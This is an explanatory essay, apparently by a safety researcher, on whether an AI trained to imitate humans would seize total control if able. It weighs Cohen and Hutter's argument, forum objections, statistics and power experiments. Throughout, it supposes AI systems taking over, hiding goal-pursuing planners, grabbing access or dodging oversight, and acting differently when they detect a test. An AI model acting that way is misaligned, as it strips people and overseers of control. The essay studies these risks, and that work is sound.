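# Would an AI That Imitates Human Behaviour Seize Total Control If It Could?

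## What has to be judged, and the ideas needed to judge it

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people did, so that it acts as they would have. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to imitate human writing. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable imitator would be safe. Some argue that a system that behaves like a person would not take over the world, because no person ever has. Critics answer that no person has ever had the chance, so nobody knows what a person would do with it.

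Suppose a company spends several years recording every email, keystroke and click from its office workers, along with what was on their screens at the time. It trains an AI system to do what they would have done and uses it in the accounts department. One day, the passwords and connections within the system's reach would let it take over the banks, the power grids and the armed forces before anyone had time to respond. None of the recorded workers ever faced such a choice. The question is whether the system would take control or continue its accounting work.

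The recording part of this case has already happened. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, and that Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

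*The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, from the small San Francisco company Standard Intelligence, describes FDM-1, a model that predicts the next key press or mouse movement from video of a computer screen. The company first trained a helper model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors, so that it could infer actions from changes on the screen. For example, if a "K" appears, someone probably pressed the K key. The helper then labelled 11 million hours of video recorded by other people, and FDM-1 learned from part of it. FDM-1 can shape a gear in a design program, but this is far short of what seizing control would require.

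### How training by imitation works, and how training by reward differs

An imitation learner is a system trained to assign each action the probability that a person in the same situation would take it. Its demonstrators are the people whose recorded behaviour it copies. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend such systems against the claim that they could cause human extinction. In the training procedure their draft describes, a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters, receives a context and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the parameters to make the action the person actually took slightly more probable, then repeats this with the next record.

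In one situation from the accounts department, an invoice arrives without an order number, and a worker can write back to ask for the number, forward the invoice to a manager, or pay it anyway. In 100 such cases, the workers asked 70 times, forwarded 25 times and paid 5 times. The last two columns of the table matter only when rewards are introduced.

| Action | Model before training | After one step on "ask" | After long training | Reward | Best policy for reward |
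|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the number | 33% | 58% | 70% | 0.2 | 0% |
| Forward to a manager | 33% | 21% | 25% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Pay | 33% | 21% | 5% | 1.0 | 100% |

The untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the three actions. The usual measure of its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action, which is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. One training step on a record in which the worker asked raises the probability of asking to 58% and lowers the error on that record to 0.55. This step is far larger than a real one, to make the change visible. Over all 100 records, the average error is lowest, at about 0.75, when the model's probabilities match how often the workers took each action. A model that put 98% on asking and 1% on each alternative would average 1.40, worse than guessing evenly, because in 30 of the 100 records it would be nearly certain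 of the wrong action.

If workers do something one time in twenty, a perfect imitator also does it one time in twenty, even if it is a bad habit. So an imitation learner does not always choose the best action, or even the most common one.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely, whether or not a person would take them. Suppose the company rewards quick clearance of invoices, using the scores in the table. A perfect imitator of the workers would score 0.29 on average, while a system that always paid would score 1.0. Training therefore makes paying more likely, even though it is the action workers took least often.

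*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the aims of imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is a context from the records, y is the response a person gave, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of r(x, y), where r is the reward and y is a response the model itself produced. This second formula doesn't use human demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines imitation learning as learning from demonstrations without seeing the reward.

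The difference between reward training and imitation grows with the length of the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward training as a search through possible policies (rules for choosing actions) for the one with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Such a search can favour a first move that gives up reward now for more reward much later, even if no demonstrator would have thought of it. An imitator makes long plans only to the extent that people do.

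### Power, ability and willingness

Total control is enough power over humanity to leave everyone else defenceless. Dictators fall well short of it, since their generals can refuse orders and their neighbours can invade. The standard comes from Cohen and Hutter. They mainly argue that a system that gained total control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any human.

Capability means being able to gain total control if one tried. Disposition means what a person or system would do with that capability, whether or not they ever have it. Two bank clerks may both have clean records, one because she is honest and the other because he has never had the key to the vault. We can't tell from his record what he would do with the key.

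Matthew Barnett stressed this distinction in an April 2024 comment on Grilo's forum post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), which shared an early version of Cohen and Hutter's paper and used its title. Barnett also thought imitators were likely safe, but for a different reason, because he doubted that imitation would give them godlike powers. That is a claim about capability, so it gives no reason to think a system is safe if it already has the capability, as the one in the accounts department does.

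Seizing control is also distinct from what happens afterwards. A ruler with total control might kill everyone, neglect everyone until they died, or keep them alive and obedient for centuries. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns a system that gains total control and then causes or allows human extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 10% chance of seizing control and, if it does, a 1% chance of causing or allowing extinction. The chance of both is one in a thousand, but the chance that people lose control of the world for good could still be close to one in ten. In the same thread, Grilo was confident that the vast majority of people would not want extinction, but still granted a significant risk of tyranny if a random human suddenly gained control over everyone.

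### Whose behaviour is in question

People who ask whether an AI that imitates humans would take over often treat three questions as one. Would a typical person seize total control if they could? Would at least one person among many do it? Would the trained system do what that person would do?

The answers can differ even in a simple case. Suppose the company recorded 10,000 workers, and exactly one of them would take control of the world if she could. The typical worker would not take control, but some worker would. A perfect imitator's behaviour depends on whom it is imitating. If nothing in the context shows which worker it stands in for, it takes control one time in 10,000. If the company runs 10,000 such copies, and each gets one opportunity and chooses independently, the chance that at least one takes control is about 63%. If the context does point to the one worker, because the system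 is answering mail from her account in her style, even a single copy would almost certainly take control. These figures assume that the training worked. A system that imitates badly might take control even if none of the workers would, or fail to even if all of them would.

The exchange in Grilo's thread shows how easily the argument can shift from what people want to whom a trained system copies. Grilo began with what most people want. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people, such as radical environmentalists and religious extremists, do want mass death. Grilo replied that such groups could not afford to train the leading models, which imitate most humans. That reply is incomplete on the second question, because a model trained on everyone's writing has also learned from the extremists' writing.

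### Which systems the question fits

It best fits an idealised pure imitator, which takes every action with exactly the probability a human would, even in situations that were never recorded. No such system exists, but theorists sometimes assume something close to it. In most of their analysis, Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's exact policy is among those the learner could end up with.

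A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, comes close. Its context is the text so far, its action is the next word or piece of a word, and its demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) groups with post-training as a way to modify a text predictor for useful tasks. A model that has been through mid-training is no longer strictly a base model, so the boundary is less clear than it was.

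Unlike the office system, even a strict base model learned from writing, much of which portrays someone other than its author. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving a base model from the AI company Anthropic the opening of a story in which a man has to decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. The model continued the story by having him write a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that to predict such text, a model has to represent the characters' wishes as well as the author's. The disposition that matters may therefore be a character's, and some characters in human writing are machines.

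Deployed models are further from pure imitation. Christiano's older note *How common is imitation?* observed that imitation was already a dominant way of training (translation systems copy translators, for instance) and that reinforcement learning was the most notable exception. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of building a language model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides the training that follows the base model into supervised fine-tuning, which is more imitation, preference tuning against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning against a program such as a software test. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners under a penalty for straying from a purely predictive model. Today's assistants are therefore imitators that have also been trained on rewards,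 and conclusions about imitation apply to them only to the extent that this training has left the imitation intact. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a simulated character still accounts for everything such an assistant does.

### The checks, in order

The checks start with people, because a perfect copy can be no safer than the people it copies. They then cover the ways a real system may differ from those people.

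1. Look at the human record. People who could have taken total control and declined would count against a takeover. If nobody ever had the capability, the lack of a world ruler counts for very little either way.
2. Estimate what people do with the power they do get. A takeover looks likelier if many take all they can once nobody can stop them, and less likely if nearly everyone holds back.
3. See whether the imitation holds in unprecedented situations, meaning kinds that appear nowhere in the training data. Where it holds, human restraint counts against a takeover. Where it breaks down, that reassurance is gone.
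4. Find out where the capability would come from. A system no abler than its demonstrators will probably never get the opening. Abilities beyond any demonstrator's count for a takeover, most of all if they came from something other than imitation.
5. Search for a hidden planner, a part of the system that pursues a goal of its own while the whole appears to imitate. Finding one would count heavily for a takeover, however decent the demonstrators were. Good evidence that training removes such parts would count against.
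6. Account for any training on rewards. It counts for a takeover if rewards have made power-seeking actions more likely than they were in the base model, and against if those probabilities have stayed put or fallen.
7. Test the real model. Grabbing access or dodging oversight when the chance arises counts for a takeover. Restraint counts against, though for much less if the model could tell that it was in a test.

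## What the absence of any human world ruler shows

No one has ever ruled the whole world. Cohen and Hutter open their defence of imitation learning with this fact, in an argument of four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitation learner that gained total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
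4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such a system very probably would not gain total control and then cause or allow extinction. They think training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, which they regard as a safe target. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to defend every step of the prediction, and most of the paper answers six attempts to do so. They consider systems that plan over the long term far more dangerous, and advise regulators to restrict those and go easier on imitators.

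Cohen had made the argument alone in an earlier contest essay, with a single historical premise: "No human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone." This is true, but it would be true whatever people were like. If someone had killed everyone, nobody would be left to write or read the essay. And even in a species where most individuals would do it given the chance, it would not happen until one of them got the chance.

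The later draft avoids this difficulty by splitting the premise into one about total control and one about extinction. A world ruler who spared people would leave survivors to report it, so we can infer from the lack of any such report that nobody has ruled the world. The premise about total control describes what has happened, but the one about extinction is a claim about what people would do in a position that nobody has ever held.

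### The objection that nobody had the chance

Barnett objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the obvious reason nobody has gained total control is that nobody was ever able to. This doesn't show that nobody would have wanted it. He wrote that there are "zero data" on what a person would do if they suddenly acquired such power, and he found it easy to imagine that some people would subjugate everyone else.

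Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments, but the capability objection is not among them, either in the draft or in the abstract of the version that AI Magazine published in November 2025. They come closest to it in the draft when they consider a system that acts out a story about a superintelligent AI. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of their writing would not contain a plan that worked. That reply relies on humans being unable to take over the world and doesn't address whether people would be willing to. Elsewhere Cohen and Hutter observe, correctly, that agonising for hours over the wording of a paper looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of it, but no author has ever been able to take over the world.

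### Testing the argument with numbers

We can calculate how much we learn from the record. Let θ be the share of people who would seize total control if they had the capability. Suppose an optimist thinks θ is 1% and a pessimist thinks it is 50%. Suppose also that *n* people have had the capability, that each decided independently, and that all of them refrained. The probability of this outcome is 0.99ⁿ under the optimist's estimate and 0.5ⁿ under the pessimist's. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the optimist's estimate.

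| Capable people, all of whom refrained | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability | Likelihood ratio | Upper limit on θ (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 30 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 926 | 26% |

If nobody was ever capable of ruling the world, the absence of a world ruler was certain on both views. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and someone who began undecided between the views should stay undecided. This holds however many billions of people have lived without the capability, because none of them could have ruled the world on either view.

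If ten people had been able to seize total control and all had refrained, that would favour the optimist's view over the pessimist's by about 926 to 1. Someone who had given the two views even odds would now give the pessimist's about one chance in a thousand. Ten people would still not be enough to separate one low rate from another, since they would favour a θ of 0.1% over the optimist's 1% by only about 1.1 to 1.

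The last column gives the highest value of θ that would not make the run of refusals a surprise, meaning an outcome with a probability below 5%. This limit is the value of θ at which (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, and there is no limit if there were no capable people. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For ten people the rule gives 30%, a little above the exact 26%. If 300 capable people had all refrained, the limit would be about 1%. Lowering it to one in 10,000, the rate in the earlier example of the office with a single would-be ruler, would take about 30,000 such people.

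The rule works only if the capable people are a fair sample of everyone else. If they reached their position because others trusted them, the limit would hold only for people who inspire that sort of trust.

Perhaps a few people in history came close enough to count. Suppose that ten people each had a 5% chance of having been capable, and none of them became ruler of the world. The optimist would have given each of these outcomes a probability of 0.9995, and the pessimist 0.975. Each case then multiplies the likelihood ratio in the optimist's favour by about 1.025, and all ten together multiply it by only 1.28, so doubtful cases are weak evidence. A failed attempt also leaves the world without a ruler. Someone who tried and failed is evidence for the pessimist's view, but the absence of a ruler doesn't distinguish that person from someone who never tried.

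### What the record does support

The record is good evidence for something else. A person's chance of ending up as ruler of the world is the chance of gaining the capability multiplied by the chance of then using it:

P(rules) = P(capable) × P(seizes control | capable)

No one who has ever lived has ruled the world. Even if we count only ten billion past lives, which is deliberately low, the rule of three puts the chance that a given person ends up ruling the world at no more than about three in ten billion. A system with one person's abilities, in one person's position, is therefore very unlikely to end up doing so.

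The chance that a person seizes total control is the chance that they become able to, multiplied by the chance that they would do it if able. The product can be tiny even if only the first factor is. If half of all people would seize control when able, the record would still look as it does so long as fewer than about six people in ten billion ever became able. The system in the accounts department already has the opportunity, so the first factor is 1. Its behaviour therefore depends entirely on the second factor, and the record contains no cases that test it.

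An imitator should be judged against what the person would have done in the same situation, even if no human has ever been in it. Nobody walked on the Moon until July 1969. Suppose an imitator of astronauts had landed there in 1968 and stayed in its capsule because no human had ever stepped out. It would have matched the historical record but imitated astronauts badly. So it would not be enough for Cohen and Hutter to answer that a system that ruled the world would be a poor imitation because it would differ from every human who ever lived. They would still need to estimate what people would do if they could rule the world.

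*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which shares two authors with the paper, uses that comparison more formally. It starts from the idea that events under an imitator should unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. By this standard, a system that seizes control is a poor imitation only if its demonstrator would not have done so, and Barnett says nobody knows whether that is true.

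### Would people hold back anyway?

Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied with reasons to expect restraint that don't depend on the lack of a world ruler. He began with money. If a random person received $10 million, Grilo argued, they would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. They could do well for themselves, their family and their friends by putting the money in ordinary investment funds. A good imitator would share this contentment and so never get near total control. (Grilo gave the two sums as 0.01% and 10% of the world's resources. If $10 trillion is 10%, then $10 million is only 0.00001%, so the leap is a thousand times longer than his percentages suggest.)

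Diminishing returns do make people cautious about gambles. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same to the woman with $10 million, and that a failed attempt would leave her with $10,000. She could gain six of these steps or lose three, so the gamble appeals to her only if its chance of success is above one in three. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take it at a chance of about one in a million. However, being capable of seizing control means that the attempt would succeed. At a 99% chance of success, diminishing returns would no longer hold her back unless further wealth was worth nothing to her, so something else would have to, such as her conscience.

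Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably have diminishing returns, as people do, and avoid very large risks. But he thought nobody had taken over the world mainly because nobody had a feasible way to do it. He added that agents without diminishing returns are less worrying than they seem, because they keep making risky bets until they go broke. An agent that repeatedly stakes everything on an even chance of tripling its money has about one chance in a thousand of having any money left after ten rounds.

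Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses an example to separate the motives involved. An employee could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how content she is with her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. If success becomes almost certain, fear of failure no longer deters her. If there are also many ways to do it, she can probably find one that she minds less. Carlsmith applies this to an AI that could take over the world very easily, but it applies equally to human history. People who would probably have failed to take over the world had a reason to hold back that someone capable of it would lack.

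He also points out that society has never relied on people being trustworthy with unlimited power. It makes crime difficult and teaches children that crime is wrong, and both affect how much crime there is. We can't infer from a clean record under those conditions how much good behaviour would remain if crime became easy.

Grilo next argued that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would be wary of gaining it suddenly. Barnett again answered that the slow pace reflects what people can do more than what they want, and he found it very plausible that some people would rise much faster if they could. He seems right, because rising slowly is evidence of restraint only if some of the people who rose slowly could have risen fast. A slow rise could also still end in total control.

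Grilo also expected many imitators to exist at once. New inventions have usually spread across the economy, so he thought it unlikely that a single system would suddenly gain control over all the other AIs and all humans. Barnett agreed, but said this supported his own view, because imitators would then be safe due to their limited power rather than their motives. How well imitators would check each other also depends on how different they are. Carlsmith notes that copies of the same model have highly correlated motives, so if one copy is willing to seize control, the others probably are too. A thousand copies of one office system would therefore be a weaker check on each other than a thousand separately recruited workers.

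### The ten-trillion-dollar question

Grilo and Barnett came closest to a measurable disagreement when they discussed how many people would take an enormous fortune without broad consent. Grilo thought very few people want to acquire something like $10 trillion that way. Barnett thought many would if they could. He said the share might be under 50%, but he would be surprised if it were under 10% and very surprised if it were under 1%.

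Barnett and Grilo were answering slightly different questions. Barnett stipulated that the taker could spend the money and would suffer no penalty for how they got it. Grilo made no such stipulation when describing what people want, and in ordinary life such a scheme would probably end in ruin or prison. Both could therefore be right, but Barnett's version more closely resembles the case of an AI system capable of taking over.

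Neither of them offered any data, and the answer would not settle the question of total control. Grilo estimates that $10 trillion is a tenth of the world's resources, which would leave everyone else with nine tenths and the means to resist. Someone might gladly take the money but be horrified at leaving all of humanity defenceless. Barnett's 10% is a guess about greed under ideal conditions, so using it as an estimate of θ would be a mistake. Experiments and political records on how people use power are better evidence.

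### Safety through weakness

Barnett thought imitators were safe because they would probably not become powerful enough to take over. He thought Cohen and Hutter would have had a stronger argument if they had made this point, but that it would still have been weak support for imitation as a route to safe AI. There are countless ways to make an AI safe by limiting what it can do, and he considered it unsound to rely on weakness alone in the long run.

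Grilo asked Barnett how long a run he meant. He pointed out that people 500 years ago had little control over people today, and that nobody would say those earlier people therefore faced a high existential risk. Barnett replied that AIs might one day threaten biological humans as industrial societies threatened hunter-gatherers. But he suspected that they disagreed partly about time scales, because he was not very worried about the short and medium term.

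Imitators may also not stay weak for long. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an imitator could surpass any single human, because it learns from almost everything people have written and can search and act at a computer's speed. If so, the weakness that reassured Barnett could disappear, while the uncertainty about human motives would remain.

### What remains of the claim about extinction

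The capability objection mainly weakens the premise about total control. The premise about extinction survives because Cohen and Hutter never based it on the historical record. Nobody has held total control, so nobody has had to decide from that position whether humanity should go on, and the record gives a likelihood ratio of 1 for this choice as well. Support for the premise has to come from what people want in ordinary life. Grilo observed that a ruler who endorsed extinction would be endorsing their own death and the deaths of their family and friends. He also thought that people seek power largely to win praise, which requires other people. Barnett, too, was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want to cause extinction, though he stressed that this was an extrapolation, not something that thousands of years of history directly supported.

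What people ordinarily want is better evidence about whether an AI that imitates them would kill everyone than about whether it would seize control. Most people would be appalled at the death of everyone they love, and it is hard to see how gaining power would change that reaction. But plenty of people openly seek wealth and power, which makes their behaviour much less reassuring about control.

The premise is that very few people would accept extinction, not that nobody would, so Geoffrey Miller's examples of people who want mass death don't refute it. Grilo added that most people who argue for a smaller population would not kill anyone, even if they faced no consequences. As for religious extremists who call for the death of all non-believers, he replied that six billion deaths would be terrible but still far from extinction. This defends the premise, but it also shows that the premise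 covers little, since a ruler could kill most of the people alive without being a counterexample.

Someone who is unwilling to see humanity die out may still be willing to rule it. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with exactly the right long-term values might well take over, because control would help it bring about the good outcomes it wanted. The future might then be good, but humans would still have lost control of it. Likewise, a person who wants to end war and disease has a motive for taking power that a less caring person would lack.

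If only 1% of rulers would cause or allow extinction, as in the earlier example, the chance that a faithful imitator would seize control and then cause or allow extinction is at most 1%, however likely it is to seize control. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction therefore needs only their second premise, provided that the imitation is good. If regulators followed their advice and regulated imitation learners less strictly, the short argument would give them a reason to worry less about extinction, but not about tyranny.

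## Estimating what people would do with the power

Nobody has had total control, so anyone who wants to estimate θ, the share of people who would seize it if they could, has to extrapolate from lesser power. Experimenters can give people a little power and record what they do with it, and can assign it at random so that it doesn't go only to those who seek it. Presidents have held far more power, so their record is closer to the real case, but most of them sought it and may differ from everyone else.

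### Power over other people's money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students power over one another's pay. Of the 478 students in their first study, 162 became leaders at random. By default a leader received 220 points and a follower 190, and only the leader could change this. One option cost the leader 10 points and gave the follower 20. Another gave the leader 50 and cost the follower 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 and cost the follower 180. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and the three split these losses equally. The points were worth real money, and nobody learned who had led whom.

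Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are probabilities from a fitted model, and those for Giurge and colleagues are simple shares.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
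|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both studies, leaders with the fourth option made more selfish choices. Having more followers made leaders more selfish in the first study but not in the second.

In this design, more power also means more temptation. The fourth option tripled what a leader could take, and a leader with three followers could take 50 points while each follower lost only 20. The rise from 39% to 78% might therefore mean that power changes people, or only that more people give in when they can gain more and the harm is spread across more people. The difference hardly matters for estimating θ, because total control would also offer far more to gain.

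The second study's result depends on leaving out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to keep the students properly anonymous. When Giurge and colleagues put these leaders back in, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are. A ruler of the whole world would know almost none of the people affected.

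Bendahan and colleagues also compared what students said with what they did. Before a second experiment, they asked the students what a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% named the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, and 72 of them received two more followers after the fifth decision and the fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not named the selfish option as the responsible one, 53% of those with no extra power took it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 81% of those with extra power. A system trained on the students' poll answers would have learned much better behaviour than one trained on their decisions. This matters for language models because people's writing contains much more of what they say about power than of what they do with it when nobody is looking.

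None of these percentages is an estimate of θ. The milder selfish option, which the experimenters offered to the leaders, took three euros at Giurge's exchange rate from a fellow student who was subject to only one leader. Like Barnett's guess about the $10 trillion, the choice measures greed rather than willingness to rule everyone else. The leaders were also given their power and didn't have to seize it.

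### Paying for power

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, studied whether people would pay for power over someone else. Two players each began with $12.30. One of them could spend up to $2 on the ability to raise or lower the other's payment by as much as $4 for every dollar spent. Buying this power could only make the buyer poorer, but about 84% of players bought some at least once in 11 rounds.

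In Gidseg's classification, 28% of participants bought power repeatedly and never used it to lower the other person's payment. Another 10% also bought it repeatedly but never used it to raise the payment. A further 37% raised the payment in some rounds and lowered it in others, though on balance they left their partners slightly better off. The remaining 24% bought power at most once.

Many players also paid just as much in a version of the game where they controlled only worthless points, and many bought a wider range of choices than they used. Gidseg concludes that they enjoyed having the choice for its own sake. If so, a taste for power is common, and a steady wish to use it to harm people is much rarer. But nobody in the experiment could spend more than $2, and the other player had no say in the payment anyway, so buying power took no freedom away from anyone.

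### Power over others or freedom from them

People might want power mainly so that nobody can tell them what to do. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) tested this in nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence, wanted more of it. Experiencing power as influence over others did not predict the desire for it. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, satisfied the desire for power.

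This is a reason to expect a low θ, because someone who wants to be left alone can stop seeking power once they have a secure income and no boss. However, a person who already has enemies may never feel secure until nobody else can act against them, which requires total control. Gidseg's result also fits poorly with this account. Each player's own payment was safe whether or not they bought power, so they had no autonomy to gain, but most still bought it.

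Replications of research on power have had mixed results. In *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated an earlier experiment by Lammers and others with 295 participants instead of 113. They partly reproduced its finding about stereotyping, but not its finding that both social and personal power make people readier to act. In *Social and Personal Power*, Lammers and Stoker replied that the new data largely supported them and attributed the weaker results to an unreliable measure. The replication did not cover the nine later studies.

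Bendahan and colleagues suggested that power corrupts partly because powerful people stop seeing things from other people's point of view. The best-known experiment behind that idea, reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, failed to replicate in the one attempt listed in the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research. The atlas does list a successful replication of *The Lure of Authority*, an experiment on how people value the right to decide. Gidseg notes that research of this kind has found that people like to hold decision rights even when these do not raise their earnings. The evidence that people want to keep control is therefore firmer than the evidence about how power changes the way they think.

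### Presidents who stay and presidents who leave

A president at the end of a final term faces a milder version of the choice. The president is legally required to leave but may have the means to stay. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay on. None ignored the constitution outright. For example, they tried to amend it, asked the courts to reinterpret it, or installed a loyal successor. About a third of the attempts failed.

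The figure of one third could be too low or too high. Some presidents who left quietly would probably have stayed if they had been certain of success, as someone able to seize total control would be. But a president who wants a third term may not want to abolish the courts, let alone rule other countries.

A self-coup goes further, in that a leader who came to power by legal means seizes the powers of the other branches of government. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992 with the army's support and stayed in office until 2000. Jorge Serrano tried the same in Guatemala a year later and was out of office within about a week. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which voted the decree down within hours.

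Lists of self-coups show that some leaders will risk everything for more power, but we can't tell from them how often leaders who could carry out a self-coup do so. We would also need to know how many could have and chose not to, and nobody keeps a list of them.

Other leaders have given power up. George Washington resigned his command after winning the American War of Independence and later declined to seek a third term as president. Nelson Mandela left after one term, though South Africa's constitution allowed him two. The Roman general Sulla marched on Rome, made himself dictator and had hundreds of opponents killed, then resigned and retired to the country. His case shows why we need separate estimates for seizing power and keeping it. These men are famous partly because what they did was unusual, so we can't infer from their examples how often people give up power.

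### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No other state has come closer to having a chance of dominating all the others. Some prominent people wanted to use the advantage. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking first. But the US government did not try to conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed handing atomic weapons over to an international body, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected.

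The United States probably could not have seized total control. It had only a handful of bombs in the first two years, and the Soviet army was strong enough to overrun much of Europe in reply. If there was a 20% chance that it could have, American restraint favours the optimist, who puts θ at 1%, over the pessimist, who puts it at 50%, by only about 1.1 to 1. This is also a single case, and it concerns a government with elections and a divided leadership, which may behave very differently from one person.

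In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this episode and asks why human organisations might fail to use a decisive advantage. Diminishing returns make people and states wary of betting everything on a much larger prize. They often settle for what is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act out a role, such as loyal officer. They are unsure what an unprecedented act would lead to, and revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can disenfranchise the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. Taking over may also require too great a sacrifice. Bostrom warns that an artificial agent need not share any of these restraints.

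An imitation learner would share some of these reasons for restraint. If the imitation is good, it would copy people's contentment with having enough, their moral rules and their attachment to their roles. But fear of fellow conspirators and of the losses a war would bring comes from the situation, and a single system that could take over easily would be in a different situation. Whether it would show similar restraint therefore depends on how much of America's restraint came from character and how much from circumstances, which we can't determine from the record of those four years.

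### The people who reach power and the people who write

Political leaders are not a random sample of humanity. People who want power are more likely to seek it, and ruthless people may be better at winning it. But voters and colleagues may screen out people they distrust. To see how much this selection matters, we can estimate what the one-third figure for presidents implies about the general population.

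If people who would overstay are no more likely than others to become president, their share of the population is also 33%. If they are five times as likely, it is 9%, and if they are twenty times as likely, it is 2.4%. If elections work well and such people are only half as likely to become president, the share is 50%. Nobody has measured this selection, so the 33% figure for presidents is compatible with very different shares in the population.

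A system trained on office workers learns from people who mostly never sought high office, so the lower figures may suit it better. A system trained to stand in for chief executives or generals would copy people who had been through the selection for such roles.

Writers are also an unusual sample, since they are literate, usually have some spare time, and want others to read them. Their subjects are even less representative. Historians write far more about Napoleon than about officers who could have attempted a coup but didn't, and a novel about someone who declines to seize power needs another source of plot. Suppose that 5% of people would take over if they could, but that writers describe such people ten times as often as the rest. Then about 34% of the people in the text who could take over would do so. A base model that met such a scene would be right to give seizure about that probability,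 because its task is to predict the text, but the figure would be far too high for people in general.

### Wei Dai on people in extreme situations

Every figure so far comes from people in fairly ordinary circumstances. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks this may make all such evidence misleading. AI systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai suspects that people do too. He came to believe that people probably behave sensibly only in a small range of situations with unclear limits, and often behave badly outside it. He had previously thought of these failures as something like rare software bugs.

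Dai gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious evolve by accident. May the player turn the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies? Evolution and upbringing never prepared anyone for such questions, so Dai sees no reason to trust our instincts about them. Always keeping the game running isn't safe either, because it could waste resources that would do far more good elsewhere. Someone with total control would constantly face such choices, and their mistakes would affect everyone.

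One commenter thought the opposite, that instinct is safer than reflection. Someone might conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, but feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other. This seems sensible for an ordinary person, who also has friends, critics and courts to correct them. A person with total control could ignore all of those and would have only their own mind to rely on.

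Dai offers no measurement, and people who behave badly in strange situations might not seize power. They might just as easily freeze or hand the decision to somebody else. But if he is right, decency in ordinary life is weaker evidence about θ than it seems, and even a flawless imitator could be dangerous because it would fail in the same situations as its demonstrators.

### Choosing whom to imitate

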